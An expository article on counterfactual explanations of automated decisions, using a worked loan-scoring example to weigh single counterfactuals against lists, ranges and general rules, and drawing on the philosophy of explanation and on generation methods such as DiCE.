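# Are counterfactual explanations more useful when they offer several ways to a better outcome?

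## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes one broader?

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a decision would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Banks, employers and insurers use statistical models to sort applications, and rejected applicants often learn little more than that they were rejected. A counterfactual explanation adds, for example, that they would have been accepted with a higher income or a better exam score. The recipient (the person affected by the decision) can understand it without knowing how the model works.

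Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea the form that most later work has kept. Their standard example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states some of the applicant's details and gives different values for them that would have changed the model's result, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. Philosophers who study "what if" statements call the situation with the smallest change the closest possible world, and the term is still used.

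Wachter and her co-authors wanted explanations to help recipients understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for a better result next time. A counterfactual can serve one of these aims and fail another. In a demonstration, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then computed what would have brought each of five students to an average prediction. For the two Black students, the changes included being white. This is worthless as advice but gives strong grounds for a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since each counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

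For much the same reason, Wachter and colleagues doubted from the start that the closest counterfactual was always the best one to give. It may depend on a fact that is correct and that the recipient cannot change, and leave out another that she could. They thought a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative, but they said so only in passing and did not test the idea on recipients.

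The aim of changing the result is now called recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines it as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model, and points out that some models offer none. If a model decides on age alone, nobody can do anything about a refusal. A counterfactual explanation is therefore different from recourse, even though one sentence can supply both. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) compares the explanation to a destination given without a route. A companion paper, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), separates two questions that a refused applicant might ask, which are what profile would have got them the loan and what actions would have given them that profile. Anyone with access to the model can answer the first, but the second also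 requires knowing how the facts of a person's life affect one another, which is much harder to find out.

### A loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants by a simple formula, with all money in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 40:

score = income + 4 × years in current job − 2 × debt

An applicant has an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 5. Her score is 32 + 8 − 10 = 30, which is 10 points below the 40 she needs, so the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have been enough: an income of 42, four and a half years in the job, or no debt. An income of 36 combined with a debt of 2 would also have been enough, since 36 + 8 − 4 = 40.

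Each of these four is a point counterfactual, one exact set of values that would have produced the favourable decision. Each is also valid, which means the model gives that decision when the stated change is made.

Which single change is closest depends on the units. In the lender's units, the change in job tenure is the smallest, since 2.5 is less than 5 or 10. If tenure is counted in months, that change becomes 30, and clearing the debt is the smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggested removing this dependence by dividing each change by the amount that the feature typically varies across people. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the spread of a feature in the data cannot by itself make different features comparable. For example, the variation in incomes across the population does not measure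 how hard this applicant would find it to earn another 10.

Assuming that everything else stays constant also causes problems. Suppose the lender tells her that an income of 42 would have been enough, and she finds a new job at exactly that salary. Her tenure drops to zero, her score is 42 + 0 − 10 = 32, and the lender refuses her again. If she changed jobs now, she would need an income of 50. If she instead stays another year and gets a raise to 38, she scores 38 + 12 − 10 = 40, which is enough even though her income is below 42. Barocas and colleagues also use income and length of employment to make this point, and *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a mortgage applicant with the same problem. The paper concludes that a warning about what *not* to change may matter as much as the explanation.

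Not every applicant can use every option. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard limits, which make a change impossible for a person, from soft limits, which make it more difficult than some other change. A feasible option is a change that the particular recipient can make. An applicant who can neither earn more nor repay anything has only one feasible option under the lender's formula, which is to wait two and a half years. When Budde and colleagues built hard limits into a method for computing recourse, the validity of its recommendations could fall substantially, because for some people few or none of the changes they can make would work.

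### Breadth and specificity

The lender could describe the way to approval in several forms.

| Form | What the lender tells the applicant | Ways to approval covered | What she has to aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point counterfactual | "With an income of 42 we would have approved you." | One | One exact figure |
| Counterfactual set | "An income of 42 would have been enough. So would 4.5 years in your job, or no debt, or an income of 36 with a debt of 2." | Four | A choice of exact figures |
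| Region counterfactual | "We would have approved you with an income of 36 or more, a debt of 2 or less and at least two years in your job." | Every combination within the limits | Exact limits |
| General rule | "You are 10 points short. Each thousand of debt repaid gives 2, each thousand of extra income 1, each further year in the job 4." | All of them | A total that she works out herself |
| Empty generality | "Improve your finances." | Impossible to tell | Nothing definite |

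Breadth is how many different ways to the favourable outcome an explanation covers. Specificity is how exactly it states what to change and by how much. An explanation can gain breadth without losing specificity. The counterfactual set, for example, covers four ways and is as exact about each as the point counterfactual is about one. Ustun and colleagues proposed sending refused applicants a list of this kind, which they named a flipset. In their illustration, a person can cut her credit cards from five to three or reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, among other options.

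A long list is broad only if it is also diverse. Diversity is the degree to which the members of a set differ from one another. "An income of 42, or 43, or 44" lacks diversity because its three members are, for practical purposes, one way to get the loan.

A range covers infinitely many combinations, but still only part of what the lender would accept. For example, an income of 42 with the debt left at 5 earns approval but falls outside the range in the table. The worst combination in a range also has to pass. Here that is an income of 36, two years and a debt of 2, which scores exactly 40, so every combination in the range would be approved. A range with incomes from 36 to 42 and debts from 0 to 5 would have looked more generous, but it would have included an applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 5, who scores 34. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse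 for Automated Decisions*, prefer ranges to points for a practical reason: people can rarely bring something like a bank balance to one precise figure, and someone who lands near an exact target has to guess whether that is enough.

The rule covers the most cases. If the applicant expects to reach an income of 39 and a debt of 3, that combination matches no item on the list and lies outside the range. With the rule, she can work out that she gains 7 points from income and 4 from debt, for a total of 11, one more than she needs, though she has to do the sum herself. In this example she could also have worked out the rule from the list, provided she knew that the formula only adds and subtracts, because the list shows that 10 thousand of income counts as much as 2.5 years or 5 thousand of debt. Most real models are not this simple, and how researchers get lists, ranges and rules out of them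 is a separate technical subject.

A rule is also more general because it applies to more people. "An income of 42" is right for this applicant but wrong for another who has the same debt and started work last week, whereas the rates in the rule hold for everybody the lender scores. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual, partly by whether they explain one case or a model's behaviour as a whole. They find that nearly all existing methods produce just one of these types, a set of new values that changes the decision when put into one person's record.

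Breadth and specificity can conflict for two reasons. The first is that people have limited attention. A model may use hundreds of features, and Barocas and colleagues observe that an explanation suggesting changes to each of them would overwhelm anybody. If a recipient will read only a few lines, each added alternative leaves less room for detail about the others. The second reason is that a vague phrase can replace the exact targets. American lenders, who have to give refused applicants their main reasons, tend to write things like "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which names a feature but leaves out the amount. "Improve your finances" is worse. It sounds broader than anything else in the table because it covers both a raise and a repayment. But it also covers a raise from 32 to 35, which brings her to 33 points. She can't tell which improvements are enough, and wouldn't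 guess that staying in her job counts.

People may not notice when an explanation contains no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to begin claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants received an explanation with real information about how the best age depends on the circumstances, a third received a "placebic" explanation that contained nothing new, and a third received none. In ten further cases without help, people who had read the informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had read the placebic ones, who did no better than those who had received no explanation. Yet participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. The study's explanations taught people a task rather than giving them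 counterfactuals about a refusal, so the result applies here only by analogy, but it is still a good reason not to judge general advice by how well people like it.

### What "useful" can mean

An explanation can be useful to its recipient in at least three ways. It may help her understand the decision, so that she knows why the lender refused her and can predict how it would treat a slightly different application. It may help her choose the path that she finds least burdensome in money, time and effort. Or it may help her obtain the outcome, if she makes the change, applies again and gets the loan. Contesting a decision, which Wachter and colleagues listed as a separate aim, depends mainly on understanding it, because she has to know that debt counted against her before she can object that the lender recorded her debt incorrectly.

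An applicant can have one of these without the others. One who hears only about the income of 42 may work extra shifts for a year and get her loan, but this is a bad choice if she had savings that would have cleared the debt in an afternoon. Another may understand the formula perfectly, sensibly decide to repay, and be refused again because the lender has since raised the threshold to 45. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that a lender could bind itself by contract to honour the terms of a counterfactual for a set period.

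Breadth ought to matter most for choosing what to do. The lender does not know about the applicant's savings, or about a child at home who makes extra shifts impossible, so it cannot tell which option suits her. According to *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023), the usual motive for producing several counterfactuals is that users' needs are mostly unknown and differ from one person to the next. Specificity and validity look more important for obtaining the outcome, since a recipient can check her progress against an exact figure but not against a general aim to improve. How breadth affects understanding is harder to predict without evidence.

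Researchers were slow to test any of this on people. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that only 21% had been tested on users. Just seven of the papers compared methods in user tests.

In more recent experiments, too, the answer depended on the measure. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, had participants act as career counsellors and plan courses for students whose internship applications had been rejected. Some participants saw two counterfactuals, while others saw only a list of the factors that had contributed most to the rejection. The counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications, but they did not account for the course timetable. When the timetable made the recommended courses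 slow to complete, participants with the list got their students accepted sooner. Participants still liked the list less than the counterfactuals.

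## Is a broader explanation a better explanation?

Philosophers of science disagree about how general a good explanation should be. Much of the recent debate starts from interventionism, the account James Woodward gave in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Woodward holds that we explain an event by showing what it depended on, which lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. He means differences made by interventions. An intervention changes one factor from outside, as an experimenter does, so that any effect on the outcome comes through that factor alone.

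A minimal explanation on this account has two parts: a generalisation about how the outcome varies with some factor, and a statement of the factor's actual value. Both must be at least roughly true, and the generalisation must correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

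height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + unknown factors

Here a₁ and a₂ are the amounts that each unit of water and fertiliser adds to the plant's height. The equation explains the height because a gardener can use it to work out how much taller the plant would have grown with more water or fertiliser. It does so even though it isn't a law of nature. It may fail for other plants, and it fails for this one if the gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day.

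By this standard, "With an income of 42 we would have approved you" is only half an explanation, because it gives the different outcome but omits the generalisation. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, raise this objection to the methods that followed Wachter and colleagues. In their example, a bank's model turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and he learns that $35,000 would have been enough. That is consistent with a model in which his salary made no difference until it reached exactly $35,000, and also with one that would have approved him at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They conclude that counterfactuals explain little without an equation to support them.

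Mr Jones would probably feel that he had learned something, and he might be right. But much of what he learned would rest on his own assumption that the bank wants higher incomes and will accept any income over the figure. When readers have no such assumption to draw on, a true counterfactual is merely puzzling. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had filled in the form on a different browser, and she would have no idea what to make of it. A reader's assumption can also be wrong, because a model may not treat income the way people expect. The usefulness of a bare counterfactual therefore depends on whether the reader generalises from it correctly.

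### Depth, breadth and guidance

Hitchcock and Woodward hold that a more general explanation is better, but they restrict what counts as general. They call one explanation deeper than another if we can use it to answer more questions about how *this* outcome would have differed. Covering other cases does not make it deeper. They imagine two neural circuits, one that snails and humans share and another that occurs in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the shared circuit apply far more widely, but if both sets hold up under the same interventions, they explain equally well. Similarly, joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases produces a statement of wider scope, but it doesn't help us understand any better why a stone took three seconds to fall. Newton's laws do deepen the explanation, because we can use them to work out how long the stone would have taken on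 a planet of a different mass.

This removes one apparent advantage of the lender's general rule. The rule holds for every applicant, but that does not make it a better explanation of one applicant's refusal. It is better because it covers any combination of income, tenure and debt she might have had, whereas a set of exact figures covers only isolated points. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a doctored version of Galileo's law that is right at a few selected heights and wrong in between, and they are inclined to deny that it explains anything. They would require a generalisation to hold throughout some range around the actual values. A list of four counterfactuals leaves the cases between its points open, whereas the doctored law gets them wrong.

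Hitchcock and Woodward acknowledge that depth can conflict with accuracy. They give the example of economics, where old-fashioned studies of institutions often get the details right but explain little. The modern theory of industrial organisation explains more but fits particular firms less well. Similarly, one broad and slightly inaccurate rule may explain a model better than many narrow rules that are each exactly right. White and d'Avila Garcez recommend a method called CLEAR, which fits an equation to a model's behaviour around one person and checks it against real counterfactuals. In one case, the model gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing that person's status to married raised the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. That 0.04 error hardly matters to someone who wants to know what part marriage plays in the model, but it could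 badly mislead an applicant who plans to finish just above a threshold.

Generalisations also differ in how wide a range of surrounding circumstances they hold in, which Woodward calls their stability. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) divide stability into two virtues. A generalisation has breadth if it holds in a wide range of circumstances. "This gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it, whereas "this gene causes risk-taking" is true almost anywhere. A generalisation has guidance if it states the circumstances it depends on. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" covers the same cases of heart disease as "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", because the high-density kind is mostly harmless, but a doctor who knows the first statement also knows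 which patients with high cholesterol to worry about.

Breadth in this sense is different from the breadth of a counterfactual explanation, which depends on how many ways to approval it covers. "A score under 40 leads to refusal" is as broad in the philosophers' sense as anything the lender could say, because it holds for every income, tenure and debt, but it gives the applicant no way to approval that she could recognise. "An income under 42 leads to refusal" is much less broad, because whether it holds depends on her tenure and debt. Adding "for someone with two years in the job and a debt of 5" doesn't make it broader, but it adds guidance that was missing for the applicant who moved to a new job at a salary of 42 and was refused again.

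### The pigeon that pecked at red

The standard example in the dispute about generality comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and not at things of other colours. One day it sees a scarlet tile and pecks. There are at least three ways to explain this:

1. It pecked because the tile was scarlet.
2. It pecked because the tile was red.
3. It pecked because the tile was red, or it got food, or someone tickled its chin, or an electrical signal stimulated its cerebellum.

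The second seems best, because the first includes an irrelevant detail and the third hardly tells us what happened. Franklin-Hall (2014) gives the third explanation in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, where she supposes that any one of the four stimuli would have made this pigeon peck. She uses it to argue that interventionists cannot justify the preference for "red".

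Woodward tried to justify it by saying that a good explanation is proportional, meaning it cites a cause with just enough detail to account for the effect. Franklin-Hall replies that "scarlet" can meet this standard too. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so if we contrast those two, cause and effect match as neatly as they do with red and not-red. "Scarlet rather than cyan" does leave out crimson, green and everything else. But if we therefore demand that an explanation cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck, "red" is better than "scarlet", and the third explanation, a disjunction (a statement of the form "A or B or C"), is better still because it covers even more. The same demand would spoil ordinary scientific explanations. An ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would have to say instead that there were more foxes, or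 a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists can't rule out the disjunction by appealing to stability. A statement about all four stimuli does depend on more conditions than a statement about red alone, because each stimulus works only under its own conditions. The pigeon needs light to see red, for instance, but not to respond to food. However, she argues that nothing in interventionism prevents us from writing those conditions into the disjunction, item by item. The result is perfectly stable, covers all four stimuli, and is even further from anything a scientist would say. She concludes that interventionists need some further restriction on the factors that an explanation may cite.

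Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that they need no such restriction. He defines one explanation as more abstract than another when the fact cited in the second entails the fact cited in the first, but not the other way round. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because a scarlet tile must be red, but a red tile can be another shade. The disjunction is more abstract than either. He then asks which factors were difference-makers, or "loci of explanandum-changing interventions", meaning factors that would have changed the outcome if they alone had been changed.

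His principle of Specificity, which is narrower than the everyday word, compares an explanation that cites one factor with a rival according to which that factor or one of several others was responsible. If the one factor was a difference-maker and the others were not, the explanation that cites it alone is better, other things being equal. The disjunction fails as follows:

- Change the tile from red to green and do nothing else, and the pigeon does not peck. The colour was a difference-maker.
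- Nobody had tickled the pigeon, so preventing a tickle would have changed nothing. Adding a tickle would have changed nothing either, because the pigeon was going to peck anyway.
- The same holds for the food and the electrical signal.

"Red" is therefore a better explanation than the disjunction. Blanchard objects that someone who hears only the disjunction might think that withholding food would have prevented the pecking.

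Blanchard argues that the same principle does not favour "scarlet" over "red", even though "red" amounts to "scarlet, or crimson, or some other red", because the shades are alternatives that exclude one another. A tile has one colour at a time, so turning it green stops the pecking whichever shade of red it was, and an explanation that leaves the shade open suggests no false remedy. Tickles, food and tiles are distinct factors. Each can be present or absent whatever the others are, so removing one does not remove the rest. The verdict depends mainly on this distinction between alternatives and distinct factors, but also somewhat on how we describe the shades. Blanchard pairs each red shade with a colour that is not red. A factor that recorded only whether the tile was crimson would fail his test, since the tile was not crimson to begin with and turning it crimson would have changed nothing.

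It also underlies his second principle, Exhaustivity. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it gives the right outcome for every value that a rival covers and also for further alternatives to those values. "Red" is better in this way than "scarlet rather than cyan". The disjunction is not better in this way than "red", because food and tickles are not alternative colours. It also loses information, since nobody could learn from it that changing the tile would have been enough.

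The two principles need not be traded off. A more abstract explanation is better unless it brings in factors that made no difference. Blanchard gives the example of a rock that breaks a window at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed over 3 would have broken it. The better explanation is that the rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second. Similarly, given the applicant's tenure and debt, an income below 42 explains an automated refusal better than an income of exactly 32. This range is the right kind of generality because it covers alternative values of a single factor. "Your financial circumstances" would be a worse explanation because it mixes income with distinct factors that may have played no part.

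### Lists of options and the reasons for a refusal

A list of ways to approval, such as "an income of 42, or a guarantor, or a large deposit", looks a lot like a disjunction. But there is a good argument that it is not a bad explanation of a refusal, even if "red, or food, or a tickle" is a bad explanation of the pecking.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income of at least 42, a guarantor, or a deposit worth half the loan. An applicant is refused because she lacks all three. If she had any one of them and nothing else changed, the lender would approve her. All three are therefore difference-makers by Blanchard's test, unlike the tickle and the food.

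A refused applicant is more like a pigeon that did *not* peck, because she has met none of the sufficient conditions. The comparison with the pecking pigeon is misleading because that pigeon had met one, so the others played no part in its pecking. If a pigeon sees a green tile, gets no food, feels no tickle and stays still, each missing stimulus is part of the explanation, because any one of them would have made it peck.

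Although the remedies are joined by "or", the causes are joined by "and", because the applicant had no such income and no guarantor and no deposit. All three together entail that the applicant had no such income, but the reverse doesn't hold, so by Blanchard's definition of abstraction the full list is *less* abstract than a single item from it. A list with more ways to approval is a more detailed account of why the lender refused, so it cannot be faulted for including too little about what happened.

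Franklin-Hall's own distinctions support the same conclusion. She describes a car crash that would not have happened if the road had been dry, or if the driver had been calm. The wet road and the driver's anger are separate causes of the crash, and she calls explanations that cite different causes of one event "horizontally" related. Her objection to the disjunction is about "vertical" comparisons, where explanations describe the same cause in more or less detail. When a refusal has three unmet conditions, those conditions are separate causes, as in the crash.

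Keeping the items apart also has a practical benefit. In a reply to Franklin-Hall that Blanchard summarises, Woodward points out that if we treat the pigeon's stimuli as separate causes, we can see that blindfolding the pigeon would stop the red tile from having an effect, but not the food or the tickle. We lose that information if we lump the stimuli into one factor. Similarly, an applicant who learns about three separate conditions knows that losing her job would not stop her from finding a guarantor.

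Some refusals do resemble the pecking. Suppose a landlord's software turns down anyone with an income under 30, a past eviction or unverified identity papers, and it turns down a woman only because of her income. A letter that gives the reason as "your income, your rental history or your identity papers" has the same fault as the pigeon's disjunction, because she might conclude that a new passport would have helped. The argument for lists therefore applies only to conditions that would each have brought approval, not to conditions that could each have brought a refusal.

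If a tenant has both a low income and an eviction, correcting either failing would still leave the other, so by the simple test neither made a difference. Blanchard discusses a similar case, in which a measure needs one vote to pass and gets two. Interventionists generally count each vote as a cause, because it would have been decisive if the other had gone the opposite way. By that reasoning, both failings help to explain the refusal. But the tenant would have to correct both to be accepted, so it would be false to tell her that correcting either one is enough.

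### Where the argument is weaker

Many lenders do not use a set of separate conditions. The lender with the scoring formula, for example, adds up points. The three single changes that would have got its applicant the loan all pass the test, but they are different ways to make up the same shortfall of 10 points, and there are endless others, such as an income of 37 with a debt of 2.5. The formula explains them all. With an additive score, then, the argument answers the objection that the list is vague but does not show that the list is the best explanation.

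Additive scores also cause trouble for the simple test. Take an applicant with an income of 28, two years in her job and a debt of 3, who scores 28 + 8 − 6 = 30. Clearing the debt would raise her score only to 36, still short of the 40 she needs, so by the simple test the debt made no difference to the refusal, although it lowered her score by 6 points. The repair used in the voting case works here too. If her income had been 32, clearing the debt would have raised her score from 34 to 40. The repaired test therefore counts the debt as a cause of the refusal, even though repaying it would not have got her the loan at her actual income.

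When an option combines several changes, each change must also be necessary for that option to work. Blanchard remarks that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had changed the colour of both the tile and the Golden Gate Bridge, yet the bridge had nothing to do with it. Without this requirement, "an income of 42 and a new telephone number" would count as a valid option too.

A broader explanation can also be too long to understand. Clarke (2016), in *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, considers replacing the concept of an acid with a list of particular acid solutions, such as hydrochloric and sulphuric, that perhaps never ends. The list would apply to exactly the same liquids. An idealised inquirer could use it, but human beings cannot take in propositions that complex, so they need the general concept. A complete list of the ways to get approval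 from a large model has the same problem. Although each item belongs in a complete explanation, reading them all may not help anybody understand the refusal better.

The test also allows a very wide range of things to count as causes. The applicant would have got her loan if she had bribed an official, or if a clerk had mistyped her income, so the absence of the bribe and the absence of the typing error both count as causes of the refusal. With an automated decision, the model's inputs provide a natural limit on which causes to consider, but some of those causes will still be irrelevant to the person concerned. If the lender runs a special scheme for army veterans, not being a veteran was one of the reasons for the refusal, but few civilians would want to be told that.

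### Explaining a decision and advising its recipient

In Woodward's theory, an intervention need not be something that anyone can carry out. If a 40-year-old applicant would have got the loan at 50, her age explains the refusal as well as her income does, so it belongs in a full explanation, though not in advice about what to do this year. Franklin-Hall considers a proposal by the philosopher John Campbell to prefer factors that we can currently manipulate. She doubts that it suits science, because the right explanation of an event would then depend on the tools people had at the time. For advice, this dependence is an advantage, because a factor that the recipient cannot change is of no use to her, however much the refusal depended on it.

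Explanation and advice also concern different times. The explanation of the pecking is about one occasion, when nobody had offered food and changing the tile would have been enough to prevent it. A keeper who wants the pigeon to stay still tomorrow needs to know about the red things, the food and the tickles, because any of them might turn up. The disjunction that made a poor explanation contains exactly the information she needs. Blanchard distinguishes finding a change that would have altered the outcome in the actual situation from finding conditions that guarantee a different outcome. The disjunction does better at the second. A refused applicant is like the keeper, since she will apply again in circumstances that may have changed. She may need to hear that she should stay in her job, even if two years' tenure was not why the lender refused her.

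How general the advice should be depends on the user's goal. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, and cures some patients with another variant but makes others worse. "The treatment causes recovery" covers all the recoveries, while "Among patients with the first variant, the treatment causes recovery" misses some but is safer to act on. They hold that the choice depends on whether one cares more about maximising benefits or avoiding harm. "Repay your debts" presents the same choice if some applicants would have to spend savings that the lender also counts in their favour. A debt adviser with hundreds of clients might accept a tip that usually works, but an applicant with only one chance to reapply has more reason to want the conditions spelled out.

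White and d'Avila Garcez think that a proper explanation needs an equation, but they do not propose giving it to everyone. A data scientist may want the version most faithful to the model, with all its interactions and exponents. For a bank customer, they suggest, a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals might be enough. They did not test this on customers.

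## How are lists, ranges and rules of alternatives produced?

To produce a counterfactual, a program has to get the favourable decision from the model while staying close to the recipient's actual values. Wachter and colleagues put both demands into one quantity, and a computer adjusts a candidate c until that quantity is as small as possible:

cost of c = penalty for the wrong decision on c + distance between c and the actual case

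If the penalty measures how far the model's output is from a perfect score, the search continues past the threshold and recommends larger changes than the recipient needs. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore use a penalty that drops to zero once a candidate is safely over the threshold. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, replaces the penalty with a strict requirement that the decision be favourable, because a weak penalty lets through candidates that fall just short of approval and a strong one makes the search unstable.

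Either way, the search returns a single point. Wachter and colleagues suggested restarting it from different places and keeping all the answers. That can work with a complicated model, where a search may settle on any of several good solutions. Russell notes that there is only one solution when the model simply adds up points, as the lender's does, so every search ends in the same place.

### From one counterfactual to a list

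Russell's program builds a list of counterfactuals by finding the closest one, banning the change it contains and searching again. If a ban leaves no way to reach the favourable decision, the program lifts that ban. It stops when it gets the same answer twice in a row.

The lender's applicant has an income of 32, two years in her job and a debt of 5. If we measure distance in the lender's units, the program first returns 4.5 years in the job. When changes to tenure are banned, it returns a debt of zero, and when changes to debt are banned as well, it returns an income of 42. Banning changes to income too would leave her nothing to change, so the program lifts that ban, gets 42 again and stops. The list contains all three single changes but not the combination of an income of 36 and a debt of 2, because at each step either a single change was shorter or changes to debt were already banned.

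Real credit records can mix numbers with codes. In data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the entry for months since the last missed payment is either a number of months or a code, such as −7 for "condition not met" or −9 for "no bureau record". A search that treats the codes as ordinary numbers can return impossible values. When Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for law students, they often got values for race such as −0.7 and had to fix the variable by hand. Russell adds constraints to ensure that every counterfactual is a record that could exist.

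Russell also reran the law school example with a simpler model. Wachter and colleagues had given each student a single counterfactual, which mentioned race only for the two Black students. Russell's list for one student, who was not Black and had an above-average predicted grade, gave three changes that would have made the prediction below average: an entrance exam score of 33.9 instead of 39, a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or being Black. Even someone who benefits from the model's bias can therefore see it in the list. Another student's list had only one item, a higher exam score, because no other change would have worked without it.

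The FICO lists get worse as they get longer. One homeowner's list starts with an option that requires three changes and ends with one that requires thirteen, including an oldest credit account of 803 months (almost 67 years) instead of 88. Russell printed the full lists only for completeness and recommends shortening them before showing them to consumers. The later options are also less diverse, because once a few large changes have brought an application almost to the threshold, the program tends to keep those changes and vary minor details.

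Mothilal and colleagues choose all the members of a set together. Their method, DiCE (short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), looks for the set with the lowest value of

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the actual case − λ₂ × diversity

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much closeness and diversity count. In their experiments they were 0.5 and 1. To measure diversity, the method fills a square grid of numbers, K, with one row and one column for each counterfactual:

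K_ij = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

Diversity is the determinant of K, a single number that mathematicians compute from such a grid. Every counterfactual is at distance 0 from itself, so the diagonal consists of ones. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is

1 × 1 − 1/(1 + d) × 1/(1 + d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

For two options, the determinant is 0 if they are identical, 0.36 at a distance of 0.25, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. It therefore rises fastest when the options are close together, and moving two very different options further apart barely increases it. In a larger set, one exact duplicate brings the determinant down to 0 however varied the other members are, because two rows of the grid are then the same. The average distance between members would not fall as sharply.

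We can try this on the lender's applicant. Suppose that a difference of 10 in income or 5 in debt counts as a distance of 1, and that distances in different features add up. Without the penalty, four possible pairs compare as follows. A lower total is better.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from her application | Determinant | 0.5 × distance − determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 42, and income 42 again | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
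| Income 42, or income 44.5 | 1.125 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Income 42, or income 52 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Income 42, or no debt | 1 | 0.89 | −0.39 |

The highest-scoring pair is the one a sensible adviser would choose. But "42 or 52" also scores higher than "42 or 44.5", although an applicant who knows that 42 is enough has no use for either higher figure. The formula gives higher scores to options that are numerically further apart, which is only a rough measure of whether they give her different things to do.

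Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail, with up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct. Methods with no diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the researchers requested more counterfactuals. DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse as theirs, but its counterfactuals were further from the person's actual values. On simple additive models, DiCE found more valid counterfactuals than Russell's method did, and they were more diverse. In the bail data, which has only five features, Russell's method found at most four counterfactuals per person.

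High diversity scores do not guarantee good advice. One of their examples is a single woman of 22 with a high-school education and a service job, whom the model predicts to earn $50,000 or less. DiCE offered four alternatives:

- a master's degree, marriage, an age of 65 and being male
- a doctorate, self-employment and an age of 34
- a white-collar job with 33 hours a week, marriage and an age of 47
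- professional school, marriage and 57 hours a week

They differ in almost every respect, and only the last leaves out things she can't change or can only wait for. Mothilal and colleagues expect a user or an expert to mark some features as fixed and set limits, such as a maximum income, before the search runs. They also propose a filter that removes combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age, that break known causal rules.

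DiCE doesn't guarantee validity, since its search can get stuck before all the counterfactuals in a set have crossed the threshold. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that at least 96% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on average for three datasets about income and credit, but as few as 68% for hospital triage records. A lender can easily run each counterfactual through the model and delete those that fail, but the recipient then gets a shorter list.

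A program can also fill a list with records of real people who got the favourable decision. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, compared four programs, three of them versions of DiCE, and found that invented records did better than records from the training data on validity and privacy. Real records raise a privacy problem because a bank that used them would be describing one customer to another.

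DiCE is still a standard point of comparison. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition and adds expert knowledge. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline and extends recourse to models that make predictions from examples supplied with the question. Methods like DiCE assume a fixed, trained model, but here a different set of examples can change the decision.

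### What counts as a different option

Researchers do not agree on what diversity means. Laugel and colleagues compared 33 methods and found three definitions. In 24 methods, counterfactuals are diverse if their feature values are far apart. Six require different actions, such as repaying a debt instead of earning more. Four vary the criteria for a good counterfactual, so one option might change as few features as possible while another keeps the total change small. One method uses both the first and third definitions.

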